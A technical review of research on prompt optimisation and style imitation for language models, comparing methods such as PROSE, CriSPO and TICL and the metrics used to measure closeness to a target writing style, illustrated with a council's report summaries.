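Dropping the speed limit is clearly right, because it belongs to one report, but dropping the objections may be a mistake. Perhaps the office always records objections, and nobody objected to the other three decisions. The judge in PROSE cannot check this, because it receives only the finished summary and not the report behind it. The council could fix this by giving the judge both texts and phrasing the rule as a condition: "If residents objected, say how many."

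PROSE sometimes dropped a good rule because of its phrasing. In one of Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' examples, the user's true preference was for rhetorical questions, but the model wrote "Use rhetorical questions sparingly". The judge rejected the rule because the user asked many of them.

### How much each step adds

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE on summaries and emails with Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. GPT-4o also simulated the users and judged the results. The researchers scaled the scores so that a model given no information about the user's preferences gets 0 and one given the true preferences gets 100. PROSE's reported gain of 33% over CIPHER is a difference of 33 points on this scale. The table shows each version's score, averaged over tasks and models.

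| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| CIPHER | 40 |
| CIPHER's approach with PROSE's prompts | 61 |
| PROSE, user's text only, no draft for comparison | 58 |
| PROSE, one comparison with a draft | 62 |
| PROSE, several revisions, but always with the first draft | 70 |
| PROSE in full, with a new draft after each revision | 73 |
| PROSE in full, but without verification | 71 |

About 21 of the 33 points come from better-worded instructions to the model rather than from anything new in the algorithm. Repeated comparison accounts for most of the rest. In total, comparison adds almost 15 points over what the model achieves by inferring from the user's text alone, and more than half of that gain comes from allowing several revisions.

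Verification adds less than two points, which is within the margin of error. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that many of the rules it removed were irrelevant, such as "include personal details about characters", and that the model would mostly have ignored them anyway. The council has more reason to verify its rules, since a stray detail from one report could make other official summaries false.

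PROSE was no better than CIPHER at working out what the simulated users wanted. A judge rated the similarity between learned and true preferences at 1.49 out of 4 for PROSE and 1.46 for the better version of CIPHER. The models had particular trouble with preferences about the overall form of a text. If the user wanted a tweet, for example, the model might write separate rules about hashtags and emojis. Those rules can produce a text that looks right without identifying that the user wanted a tweet.

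Repeated revision can also reverse earlier changes. In one example, the first description called for symbols or emojis, the third limited them, the fourth encouraged emojis for emphasis, and the fifth called for fewer. One reference text is not enough to show how many emojis the writer normally uses.

PROSE uses about six times as many tokens as the single-step version with the same prompts. Its performance also depends on the order of the rules. Sorting them by length, instead of keeping the model's original order, lowered performance by 11%.

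The simulated users had striking styles, such as "blatantly sarcastic" emails and summaries in the style of old-time radio. A council's style is much closer to how a model writes by default, so the differences would be smaller and harder to find. I expect the gains to be smaller too.

 

### Does the comparison need a draft?

A draft shows the optimiser model what the task model already does by default, so it should help the optimiser avoid useless rules. But in the PROSE experiments, adding a single draft raised the score by only four points, and it didn't help at all with GPT-4o.

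In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) had a large model write a default version of each text, compare it with the real one, and write rules that would close the gap. They then fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3 8B, to predict these rules from the task alone. For a new task, the small model writes the rules and the large model follows them. The large model's weights stay fixed, and each task gets its own rules rather than sharing a single learned prompt.

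The texts were emails from the energy company Enron, articles from *The New Yorker* and Amazon reviews. A language model had reduced each text to bullet points, which served as the task. GPT-4o preferred the results to the large model's default output 74% of the time, and human evaluators preferred them 85% of the time. The method also beat a small model fine-tuned to write the texts directly, which human evaluators disliked because it made up important facts.

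Shashidhar and colleagues also trained a version on rules that the large model wrote from the real texts, without a default draft for comparison. GPT-4o preferred the comparison-based rules 63% of the time, but human evaluators preferred them only 52% of the time, close to chance. Together with the PROSE results, this suggests that much of the useful information is in the reference text, and that a draft helps most when the model can revise its rules and try again.

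Who wrote the rules also affected how well they worked. Rules written by expert human annotators performed 16.8% worse than rules written by the model, even though the annotators had tried to be clear and specific. Shashidhar and colleagues suggest that people and models interpret words like "concise" differently. They also found that Llama models followed rules written by other Llama models better than rules written by GPT-4. The council's editors should therefore test their rules on the model that will use them.

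To check that the small models had learned individual styles, the researchers trained five of them on five Enron employees and tested each one on all five employees' emails. Each model generally got its best BERTScore on its own employee's emails. This is encouraging, but BERTScore compares meaning, so part of the match could come from what each employee usually wrote about rather than their style.

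### Comparing one aspect at a time

*CriSPO* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a critic to the kind of scored search that OPRO uses. The critic, a language model, compares a batch of drafts with their references, because a score alone does not show whether a draft is too long, too formal or in the wrong format.

The critic lists how the drafts differ from the references, such as in length, precision or style. For each difference, it describes the fault and suggests a change to the prompt. The optimiser model then receives the best earlier prompts with their scores, critiques and suggestions. It analyses why some prompts did better than others and writes a new one. At the end, the program returns the prompt with the best score on a validation set.

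He et al. used Claude Instant, Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to test CriSPO on summarising news articles, chats, meetings and clinical notes. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a draft shares with its reference. CriSPO's averages were 3.0 to 4.6 points higher than OPRO's, depending on the model, and 7 to 9 points higher than those of handwritten prompts. It scored lower than OPRO only once, by 0.3 points, with Mistral on chats. With both Claude models, it also beat OPRO and handwritten prompts on all five question-answering datasets.

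An example from the chat dataset shows the kind of rule CriSPO finds. The reference summary is "Ralph told Andrew a joke." OPRO's prompt specified one or two sentences with the key details, and the resulting summary was a 40-word account of the joke and Andrew's reaction. CriSPO's prompt specified one sentence with only the two most important pieces of information, and the result was "Ralph tells Andrew a Polish battleship joke that Andrew finds unfunny." This is longer than the reference, but much closer to its style.

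Listing aspects seems to be essential. On the chats, with Claude Instant, CriSPO scored 44.4 with the full critique, 42.8 with no critique, and 41.1 when the critic compared the texts in general terms without listing aspects. With three runs per version, the difference between the last two scores is uncertain, but the general critique clearly didn't help. With a fixed list of aspects (verbosity, comprehensiveness, precision and style), CriSPO scored 44.5, so the council could tell the critic which aspects to compare.

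These results are limited evidence about style, because a summary can gain ROUGE points by including the right facts. The human evaluation has the same limitation, because three annotators checked which facts from 20 reference summaries appeared in the drafts, with a penalty for length. CriSPO scored 0.63 and OPRO scored 0.59.

A prompt that brings summaries closer to the references may also make them less accurate. He et al. address this by keeping the learned prompt fixed and searching for an extra instruction to append, using both ROUGE and an automatic measure of faithfulness to the source. Faithfulness rose by 4.3 points on average, while ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.2. The council could use the same approach to keep its text accurate after learning the style.

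### Copying the reference

A model given the reference may improve its score by copying from it. Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*. Their method, SP-Refine, normally works without the reference. It describes 28 aspects of an author's style from four of their earlier texts, with quotations as evidence, and uses this profile to revise a draft.

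The quotations make the profile easy to check, and it can be quite accurate. One writer's profile predicted that their research abstract would average 24 words per sentence, and the actual average was 25.5. It also correctly predicted that the abstract would move from problem to method to results. However, its advice to avoid personal pronouns did not match the abstract, which used "we propose".

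For comparison, Patel and colleagues had three models revise drafts while seeing the reference, and told them not to copy phrases. Two of the models came much closer to the reference on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences. But 57% of the abstracts by one of these two, a DeepSeek model, had eight words in a row from the reference that appeared in neither the task nor the author's earlier texts, compared with 13% of the drafts it wrote without seeing the reference. When the researchers removed the reference and kept the rest of the procedure, the improvement almost disappeared.

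A prompt optimiser could overfit in a similar way by copying phrases from the training references into the prompt, so the council should check any learned prompt for them.

### Predicting instructions from a style embedding

In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) train a model, called a decoder, to turn a style embedding into instructions for writing in that style, so no search is needed. A style embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text, and texts by the same author get similar lists.

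Ideally, the decoder would write whichever instructions bring new text closest to the reference. If *S(r)* is the embedding of a reference text *r*, *D* the decoder, and *M(p, q)* the model's answer to a question *q* under instructions *p*, the goal is

$$\min_{D}\; \ell\Big(S(r),\; S\big(M(D(S(r)),\, q)\big)\Big)$$

where ℓ is the distance between two embeddings. Optimising this directly is impractical because, as with any prompt, there are too many possible instructions to try.

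Kim and Jurgens therefore work backwards. They start with known instructions *p*, have a model write a text *t* that follows them, and train the decoder to recover the instructions from the text's embedding:

$$\min_{D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(D(S(t)),\, p\big)$$

Here 𝓛 measures how badly the decoder predicts the words of *p*. This is supervised learning, because every training example has a right answer. If the decoder recovers the instructions perfectly, any new text and the original will come from the same instructions, so their embeddings should be close.

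To create instructions for the training data, the researchers had GPT-4o propose features such as "Use short, punchy words" in 26 categories, then removed near-duplicates by hand, leaving 1,010. They combined one to ten features at a time and had three models answer 300,000 real questions from Reddit, StackExchange and Yahoo Answers. Each model answered each question in two styles, which produced 1.8 million texts.

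The decoder is mostly an existing model, Ministral 8B, with fixed weights. Kim and Jurgens trained only a small network that converts the embedding into input for Ministral. Training took 16 hours on two graphics processors.

On texts with known instructions, the decoder recovered the instructions better than Ministral did by reading the text and describing its style directly, and a judge rated the decoder's matches 43% higher. The direct descriptions also did worse than instructions picked at random from the dataset, though this comparison is a little unfair because the random instructions already had the right format and typical wording.

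The harder test was to imitate human answers, which have no original instructions to recover. The decoder's instructions produced texts at an average distance of 27.7 from the human ones. The distance was 37.5 when Ministral was given the human answer and Kim and Jurgens' own prompt to imitate it, which gives the 26.1% improvement they report. The best of the other methods scored 35.5, so the improvement over it is 22%. The decoder also beat the best alternative by 32% and 16% on two style embeddings not used in training, so the result doesn't depend on one way of measuring style.

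The decoder's main limitation for the council is the kind of instruction it can write. Each feature in the training data is only a few words long and independent of the text's content, so the decoder might produce "use short sentences" but probably not "open with the decision: who decided what, and from when". It also reads one text at a time, so the council would have to work out which instructions are common to its 40 summaries. Kim and Jurgens trained and tested the decoder only on English answers to online questions, and they measured the imitations only by embeddings, without asking human readers whether the styles matched.

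## How is closeness to a style measured, and what do the measures miss?

A prompt optimiser keeps whichever prompt scores best, so what it learns depends largely on how the score is calculated. Some measures compare a draft with a reference text word by word, some compare it with a writer's general habits, and others use the judgement of a person or a language model. All of these scores can reflect something other than style, most often content.

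### Edit distance, word overlap and BERTScore

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Gao and colleagues sensibly used it to estimate how much work a user has to do on a draft, but it works less well as a measure of style. Suppose the approved summary ends "Officers will review the limit after a year", and two drafts end as follows.

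| Ending of the draft | Edit distance in words | Reference words it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Officers will thoroughly review the vital limit after a year. | 2 | 8 of 8 |
| Officers will revisit it in twelve months. | 6 | 2 of 8 |

The second ending is closer to the council's plain style, but the first has the better score.

Measures of word overlap have the same problem. BLEU counts how many of the draft's short word sequences also appear in the reference, and METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. Both would give the first ending a higher score, as would ROUGE. Very high overlap can also be a sign of copying. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) uses BLEU only to check whether the model has reproduced an author's texts, and treats a higher score as a warning.

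BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then matches each token with the most similar one in the other text. It should rate "in twelve months" as close to "after a year", so it would score the second ending more fairly. But because it compares meaning, a bland paraphrase of the approved summary could also score well.

### Which scores track a writer's preferences?

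Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested how well different scores reflect what a writing agent has been told about its user. They gave agents every possible subset of each simulated user's list of preferences, from none to all. An agent given more of the list should write texts that score better.

The researchers measured the agents' knowledge of users' preferences in two ways. Accuracy, which comes from Gao and colleagues' benchmark PRELUDE, uses BERTScore to check whether the preferences an agent inferred are closer to the right user's list than to any other user's. Similarity is GPT-4o's rating of how close the inferred preferences are to the right user's full list. The table shows how each measure correlates with two scores for the finished text, edit distance and the judge's score, on PRELUDE and on its replacement, PLUME. A perfect correlation would be −1 for edit distance, where lower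 is better, and 1 for the judge's score.

| Score for the text | Measure of knowledge | PRELUDE | PLUME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Accuracy | −0.43 | 0.01 |
| Edit distance | Similarity | −0.39 | −0.11 |
| Judging each preference separately | Accuracy | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Judging each preference separately | Similarity | 0.42 | 0.73 |

On PLUME, edit distance is almost unrelated to what the agent had learned. Two texts written from the same instructions can differ in most of their words. For example, GPT-4o wrote two haikus about hot dogs and one plain sentence. By edit distance, the first haiku was slightly closer to the plain sentence (16) than to the other haiku (17).

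The correlation of 0.73 is much better, but GPT-4o produced both of the numbers behind it. The judge was also given the user's true preferences. A council with a complete list of its own preferences would hardly need a search, though it could still use this method for the rules its editors can write down. A small human test also matched the judge's ranking of methods, with 16 people preferring PROSE, combined with pasted samples, to CIPHER 91.8% of the time.

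PRELUDE's lower correlations reflect several flaws in the benchmark:

- **Preferences that overlap or have little effect.** "Short", "brief" or "concise" appears in four of the five lists for summaries, and "clear" describes what a model does anyway. On emails, giving the model the true preferences raised the judge's score by less than one point on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with almost three points on PLUME.
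- **All-or-nothing editing.** The simulated user first decides whether a draft is satisfactory. If it is, the draft costs nothing, whether it meets 65% of the preferences or all of them.
- **A crude accuracy score.** A partly correct description can count as fully correct. On emails, a model that had learned nothing scored 25%, while PROSE scored 1%, even though PROSE's drafts needed only about 14 tokens of editing instead of 48.
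- **Drafts that influence the user.** As the hot dog article showed, a user who edits a draft may keep a format they would never have chosen.

In PLUME, the user and the model write separately. Each user has four preferences, such as using "&" instead of "and", chosen to differ from one another and from the model's usual behaviour. This makes PLUME a better test of whether a method can learn, but not a better test of whether it can learn a style as plain as a council's.

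### Style embeddings

Developers usually create a style embedding by training a network on pairs of texts, some by the same author and some by different authors. LUAR, a widely used embedding, was trained on Reddit posts. Because people tend to write about the same subjects repeatedly, a network trained this way can learn topics as well as style. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) describes another embedding, StyleDistance, which is meant to avoid this because it is trained on artificial pairs of texts with nearly the same content.

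If *E(t)* is the embedding of a draft and *E(r)* that of a reference text, a common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(t, r) = \frac{E(t) \cdot E(r)}{\lVert E(t) \rVert \, \lVert E(r) \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and cosine distance is 1 minus this value.

A distance of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing the usual distances between real texts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* therefore first tested six embeddings on Amazon reviews by 2,144 people, none of whom had reviewed two products in the same category. With the best version of the LUAR embedding, the average distance was 0.197 between reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. A same-author pair was closer than a different-author pair about 96% of the time.

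Those reviews were about 700 words long, and LUAR is less reliable with less text. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found that LUAR put same-author pairs closer 76% of the time when comparing single blog posts, and 96% when comparing groups of five. The council's summaries are much shorter than most blog posts, so a LUAR comparison should average over many of them.

Topic can account for much of an apparent match in style. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to identify who wrote scientific abstracts. The program attributed 53.2% of real abstracts to the correct author. It also attributed 31.0% of model-written abstracts to the original paper's author, although the model had been given only an outline of the paper and no information about the author's style. When a model imitated one author while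 describing another's paper, the program identified the imitated author in 0.3% of cases, no better than guessing. The imitations may have been poor, or the program may not have been able to recognise an author on an unfamiliar topic. Either way, content alone could produce much of the score on the original topic.

### Counted features and AI-text detectors

A simpler approach is to count features such as sentence length, punctuation and function words, which are common words like "the" and "of" that writers use whatever the topic. An editor can easily understand the result and act on it, but these counts usually ignore order. Moving the committee's decision from the first sentence to the last would leave average sentence length and the function words unchanged.

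Some features vary more than others, so researchers often use the Mahalanobis distance to put them on a common scale:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Here *z* lists the draft's features, μ is the writer's average for each feature, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations between the draft and the writer's average. If the council's summaries average 12 words per sentence with a standard deviation of 2, a draft that averages 18 is at a distance of 3.

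AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, not whether it matches a particular style. A tabloid account of the Mill Lane decision might easily pass as human-written, although no council would publish it. Detectors are therefore more useful for finding traces of a model's default voice than for measuring how closely a text matches the council's style.

### Imitating 400 writers

Authorship attribution picks the likely author of a text from a list, while authorship verification decides whether two texts have the same author. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used both, along with feature counts and the AI-text detector GPTZero, to study imitations of 400 writers of news articles, emails, forum posts or blogs.

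The measures were first checked on human writing. Verification was right for 88% to 91% of pairs, depending on the genre, and attribution ranked the true author in its top five for 80% to 96% of texts. The counted features placed 69% to 82% of texts closest to the right author, and GPTZero classified at least 99% as human.

For each text, a model then received a summary of the content and five random samples of the author's writing, and wrote its own version. Depending on the model, 95% to 97% of the news imitations and 96% to 97% of the emails passed verification, but only 50% to 66% of the forum posts and 17% to 21% of the blog posts did. The table shows how Gemini 2.0 Flash did with no samples and with five.

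| Genre | Accepted by verification | True author in top five | Classified as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% → 97% | 88% → 92% | under 1% → 20% |
| Email | 86% → 96% | 29% → 60% | 2% → 54% |
| Forum posts | 53% → 66% | 19% → 36% | 1% → 21% |
| Blog posts | 10% → 21% | 20% → 44% | 1% → 19% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models imitate writers better in structured genres. But the high score for news is weak evidence of imitation, because verification accepted 94% of articles as the journalist's even when the model had seen no samples of their writing. The score may partly reflect topic, since each imitation had the same content as the article it was compared with, and journalists tend to cover particular topics. The email results are more convincing because the samples doubled the rate of correct attribution.

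The council would face the same problem if it used verification to compare a draft with the approved summary of the same report, because almost any competent draft might pass. It would do better to compare the draft with approved summaries of other reports.

Increasing the number of samples from two to ten hardly changed any of the four measures. Choosing samples on the same topic made attribution worse. For emails, correct top-five guesses fell from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that such samples show less of the author's range. Samples of similar length slightly improved verification in every genre, but moved the counted features away from the author's. An office that chose samples using only one of these measures could therefore worsen its results on the others.

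GPTZero classified almost none of GPT-4o's news articles as human, even when GPT-4o was given samples. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero may be tuned to detect text from OpenAI's models. They did not ask human readers to judge the imitations.

### Newer models and copied sentences

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* tested newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, on the 100 Amazon reviewers with the most consistent styles. Each model read three reviews and wrote a new one about a different kind of product, so shared content was less of a problem. A review counted as a successful imitation if its LUAR distance from the samples was below 0.265, the cut-off that best separated same-author from different-author pairs.

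Gemini succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. However, Gemini copied heavily from the samples. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sample sentences, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". Two sets of reviews by the same people had only 58 matches. Telling Gemini not to copy only reduced the total to 690. LUAR cannot distinguish a writer's habits from their sentences, so copying can look like good imitation.

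Most of the other models had the opposite problem and reused fewer of the writers' phrases than the writers did. Some repetition is part of a style, and a council probably has stock phrases it wants to keep.

All the models except DeepSeek did better with reviewers whose samples were more alike. This is encouraging for a house style, which should be fairly consistent, but the same embedding measured both consistency and success.

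### LLM judges

An LLM judge can consider tone, structure and wording together, and can explain its verdict. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately LLM judges and other measures could choose which of two texts was closer in style to a reference text, using 636 cases from eight kinds of writing. The table shows how often four of these measures were right, where guessing would give 50%.

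| Measure | Two kinds of writing | Two authors, same kind of writing | Model text with or without an author sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| StyleDistance | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 15.7% | 26.3% | 41.8% |

The last column is closest to prompt optimisation, which compares one model draft with another. GPT-4.1's lead over BLEU there is small enough to be due to chance. The correct answers are also less certain in that column, because giving the model a sample may not always have improved its imitation. The smaller Llama model did worse than guessing on all three tests, so a council that chose a cheap judge without testing it could end up optimising away from the style it wanted. Jangra and colleagues found that combining different measures worked better than using any single one.

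Judges can also favour traits that another language model would detect. In Sawant's study, a judge read ten posts by each of 50 bloggers and wrote five yes-or-no questions about each blogger's style. Real posts by the blogger satisfied 42.7% of the questions and posts by other bloggers satisfied 39.0%, so the questions barely distinguished the blogger from the others. Output from a model given a written profile of the blogger's style satisfied 54.2%, more than the blogger's own posts did.

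Sawant attributes this to circularity. A language model wrote the profile by picking out noticeable traits, and the judge wrote its questions in the same way, so following the profile meant doing what the judge would check. A prompt optimiser could have the same problem, because its optimiser model also turns reference texts into a list of traits. The questions were also unstable. When the judge wrote three sets for each of ten bloggers, any two sets for the same blogger overlapped by only 22% on average.

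LUAR gave a very different result. Its average similarity was 0.756 for real posts by the same blogger and 0.626 for posts by different bloggers, but the imitations scored only 0.484 to 0.508 against their targets, lower than the average for two different bloggers. Using LUAR to compare the model's texts only with each other, though, usually showed which ones imitated the same person. The model varied its style, but within a narrow range that was far from human writing.

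Across 1,000 texts, the correlations between LUAR, the judge's trait scores and function words were all below 0.07. These low correlations may exaggerate how much the measures disagree, because all three are noisy on a single text and noise lowers correlations. They are still a good reason not to substitute one measure for another.

Small details of a test can also change a judge's verdicts. When Sawant used the first sentence of a real post as the writing prompt, the judge accepted 50% of the model's texts as possibly by the same author, even though the model had received no other samples. When the prompt was a neutral summary, the judge accepted 22%. Judges may also favour whichever text comes first, or text written by a language model. Popp and colleagues therefore had their judge compare each pair in both orders, and looked only at differences between methods, not at how often each beat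 the human author.

### Can human readers judge style?

Ordinary readers may notice that a text is stiff or badly organised without being able to tell who wrote it. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* cites studies in which people failed to detect imitations of individual writers. The council's editors know the house style much better than most readers, so their judgement should count for more. Preferably, they should judge the texts without knowing which are drafts.

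Writers' judgements of their own style can differ from automatic measures. In Baumler and colleagues' study, people who edited machine drafts felt the results represented their style just as well as their unaided writing did, but the edited drafts were closer to machine text when measured with LUAR. The correlation between the writers' ratings and the LUAR scores was only 0.244.

Perhaps the writers overlooked traces of the model's style, or LUAR measures features that they don't care about. LUAR may also have underestimated the match, because it compared each edited draft with only two unaided texts, written for different tasks. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations. The writers' ratings do matter in practice, since people were much more willing to use a text that they felt sounded like them (correlation 0.774). Nobody asked the people who might receive such a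 letter or speech whether it sounded like the writer.

A detector's score can also change sharply after edits that leave much of a draft in place. One participant changed roughly a third of the words in an apology letter, partly by switching to British spelling, and Pangram's estimated likelihood that the text was machine-written fell from almost 1 to almost 0.

### Testing a measure before using it

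Before choosing LUAR, Baumler and colleagues tested six style embeddings on their participants' unaided writing. Given one text, each embedding ranked 81 others, only one of which was by the same person. LUAR ranked the right text first 45% of the time, compared with 25% for StyleDistance and about 1% for random guessing.

The choice of embedding can affect a study's conclusions. LUAR and another embedding gave opposite results, both statistically significant, when used to test whether the machine drafts started out closer to the style of white participants than to that of participants from other groups. The samples were small, with 10 people in one group and 23 in the other.

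The council could run a similar test by asking someone from another council to summarise ten of the same reports. Write *h*ᵢ for the approved summary of report *i*, *o*ᵢ for the outsider's summary, and *R*ᵢ for the approved summaries of all the other reports. If *m* measures similarity, the share of correct choices is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,m(h_i, R_i) > m(o_i, R_i)\,\big]$$

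where the term in brackets counts as 1 if the approved summary scores higher and 0 otherwise. Both summaries cover the same report, so a measure that responds only to topic should do no better than chance. With ten reports, a useless measure would still get eight or more right about 5% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time.

The council should then repeat the test with drafts from the seed prompt in place of the outsider's summaries, since the optimiser will be scoring model drafts. This second test is not enough by itself, because an AI-text detector could pass it without measuring the council's style. A measure that passes both tests may still reward copying, so the council should also check how many phrases each draft shares with the approved summaries and compare that with how many the approved summaries share with one another.

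## Do written rules work better than samples of the writing?

Samples of the target writing usually produce a closer match than written rules alone, but adding rules to the samples sometimes improves the match further.

People can easily read and correct rules, which also take up little space. In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' experiments, PROSE's rules used about a tenth as many prompt tokens as samples. Rules also give the model fewer sentences to copy. If a model copied from the council's samples as heavily as Gemini did in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, a new summary could repeat a date or a cost from an old report.

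Samples have the advantage of containing habits nobody has put into words. The council's editors might never notice that they always give the cost in a short sentence of its own, but a model could pick this up from a few summaries. The model doesn't seem to need many samples. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best results with five, which fits the finding by Wang, Tripto and colleagues that going from two samples to ten changed little.

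### How TICL works

TICL (Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning), released by Cho and colleagues in February 2025, starts from samples and adds notes on what the model gets wrong. For each author, the program takes these steps.

1. **Start with samples.** The program holds back one of the author's training texts and puts others in the prompt, each with the task it was written for.
2. **Draft.** The model does the task for the missing text, imitating the samples.
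3. **Explain.** The model compares its draft with the author's real text, looking at length, format, paragraph and sentence structure, punctuation, syntax, voice and choice of words. It briefly explains the differences, suggests edits, and decides whether the two texts are consistent in style.
4. **Add the failure.** If they are not consistent, the program stores the draft and the explanation with the real text. Later prompts that use this text as a sample also show the draft, labelled as a bad example.
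5. **Repeat.** The program goes through the training texts four times.
6. **Choose.** The program regularly tests the prompt on the validation texts and keeps the version that an LLM judge likes best.

When the model drafted all the texts before getting any explanations, the drafts repeated the same mistakes, so the program handles one text at a time.

TICL combines samples with written advice. For the council, the final prompt might contain the approved Mill Lane summary, the draft with the phrase "provides a comprehensive overview", and a note such as "Cut the introduction and open with the decision". The note is much like a learned rule, but the model receives it alongside the text that illustrates it.

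### How well TICL performed

Cho and colleagues tested TICL on ten students, who wrote emails and essays on controversial topics, and ten journalists. Each author had only seven training texts. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from 2024, wrote the imitations, and GPT-4o also judged them.

The main comparison was with DITTO, which fine-tunes a separate copy of the small model Mistral 7B for each author. DITTO first trains the model on the author's texts, then has it write drafts and trains it to prefer the author's texts to those drafts. The table shows how often GPT-4o's text beat DITTO's and the author's own.

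| What GPT-4o received | Beat DITTO (students) | Beat DITTO (journalists) | Beat the author (students) | Beat the author (journalists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 9% | 21% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Instruction found by OPRO, no samples | 3% | 13.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Samples | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21% | 25.5% |
| Samples and a style guide | 41% | 74.5% | 12% | 21.5% |
| TICL prompt | 53% | 82.5% | 31% | 28% |

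Claude's results were similar. Its texts beat DITTO's 79.5% of the time for students and 91.5% for journalists when it used TICL, but only 2% and 23.5% when it used OPRO's instructions. Cho and colleagues suspect that Claude had already seen some of the news articles in training, because it beat DITTO in 54% of the comparisons for journalists without any samples.

The style guide also consists of written advice. The model wrote it by reading the samples, then used both the guide and the samples to write the new text. This mostly did no better than using the samples alone. TICL's explanations were more useful, perhaps because they addressed mistakes the model had made.

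To measure how much the explanations contributed, Cho and colleagues removed them and kept the bad drafts. On the students' texts, Claude's win rate against the real authors fell from 54.5% to 46%, compared with 43.5% for plain samples. The explanations' share of the gain is therefore

$$\frac{54.5 - 46.0}{54.5 - 43.5} \approx 77\%$$

The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 75%. GPT-4o lost 85% of its gain when it kept its explanations but used the final prompt instead of the one that did best in validation. These shares add up to more than 100% because the steps depend on one another, so 77% is not the amount that explanations would add by themselves.

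TICL also needs a capable model. In early tests, GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B kept writing in the style of the bad examples.

### Did OPRO get a fair chance?

Across both models, OPRO's instructions did worse than the task alone in all eight comparisons. If the only problem were that instructions contain less information than samples, OPRO's instructions should have done at least as well as no instruction. Something in the set-up was probably making the texts worse.

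One possible cause is the seed prompt, "Let's think step by step", which people normally use for reasoning problems. OPRO's template also required the model to put its thoughts and its text in separate fields, whereas TICL's template had it write the text directly.

The search also relied on a poor score, which used a style embedding to compare drafts with the two validation texts. When Cho and colleagues tested this embedding on human writing, it identified the right author 78.5% of the time for students but only 63.6% for journalists, where guessing would give 50%. TICL chose its prompts with an LLM judge, which was more accurate and more similar to the final test.

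OPRO's optimiser model received some of the author's texts but none of the drafts. It produced advice such as "Respond with rhetorical devices, simple sentence structures, and easy vocabulary", which would suit many writers. The results are good evidence that a generic instruction cannot replace samples, but much weaker evidence against the more specific rules that PROSE or GEPA might find by examining drafts.

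### Can the judge's verdicts be trusted?

A judge model may score its own writing higher, but this can't explain why TICL beat OPRO, because GPT-4o wrote both sets of texts. The GPT-4o judge also generally gave Claude higher win rates than GPT-4o, so any such bias was too weak to put GPT-4o ahead.

A more serious concern is that the judge's instructions listed the same eight aspects of style as TICL's instructions for writing explanations. TICL also used an LLM judge to choose its prompt. If the judge gave too much weight to paragraph length, for example, TICL could score well without getting closer to the author's style in other ways. This may have exaggerated TICL's lead over plain samples. It is less likely to explain why plain samples beat OPRO, since using plain samples involves no search.

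The results are also limited to writers whose style is fairly consistent and easy to recognise. On human writing, GPT-4o picked the right author 89.5% of the time for students, and 80.5% for journalists when the wrong answer was an article on a similar topic. Cho and colleagues then kept the ten writers in each group whom it recognised best, which raised its accuracy to about 97% and made its verdicts less noisy. For some of the excluded journalists, accuracy was only 58%. The council's style should be consistent, but it may be hard to tell apart from that of other councils.

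A judge that is accurate on human writing may still be poor at comparing two imitations. In tests by Jangra and colleagues, GPT-4.1 did much worse at comparing imitations than at judging human writing.

Cho and colleagues chose not to ask people to judge the imitations, partly because three annotators had been less accurate than GPT-4o on the students' real texts. But the annotators were right 85.4% of the time, so their opinions would have been a useful check. Each group of authors also had only 30 test tasks, so small differences, such as TICL's 2.5-point lead over plain samples against the real journalists, are unreliable.

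### Results with newer models

Two studies from 2026 compare written profiles with samples, though neither repeats the comparison between TICL and OPRO. Sawant had Qwen 3 32B imitate 50 bloggers, using either five of each blogger's posts or a detailed profile that the model had written from up to ten posts. Samples and profiles worked about equally well. Similarity to the blogger's real writing, measured with LUAR, was 0.508 with samples, 0.502 with the profile and 0.484 with no information about the blogger.

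Profiles scored higher than samples when the judge checked for particular traits, but that test was circular, as explained earlier. When the judge assessed whether an imitation and a real post could be by the same person, the answer was yes 31% of the time with samples and 29% with profiles.

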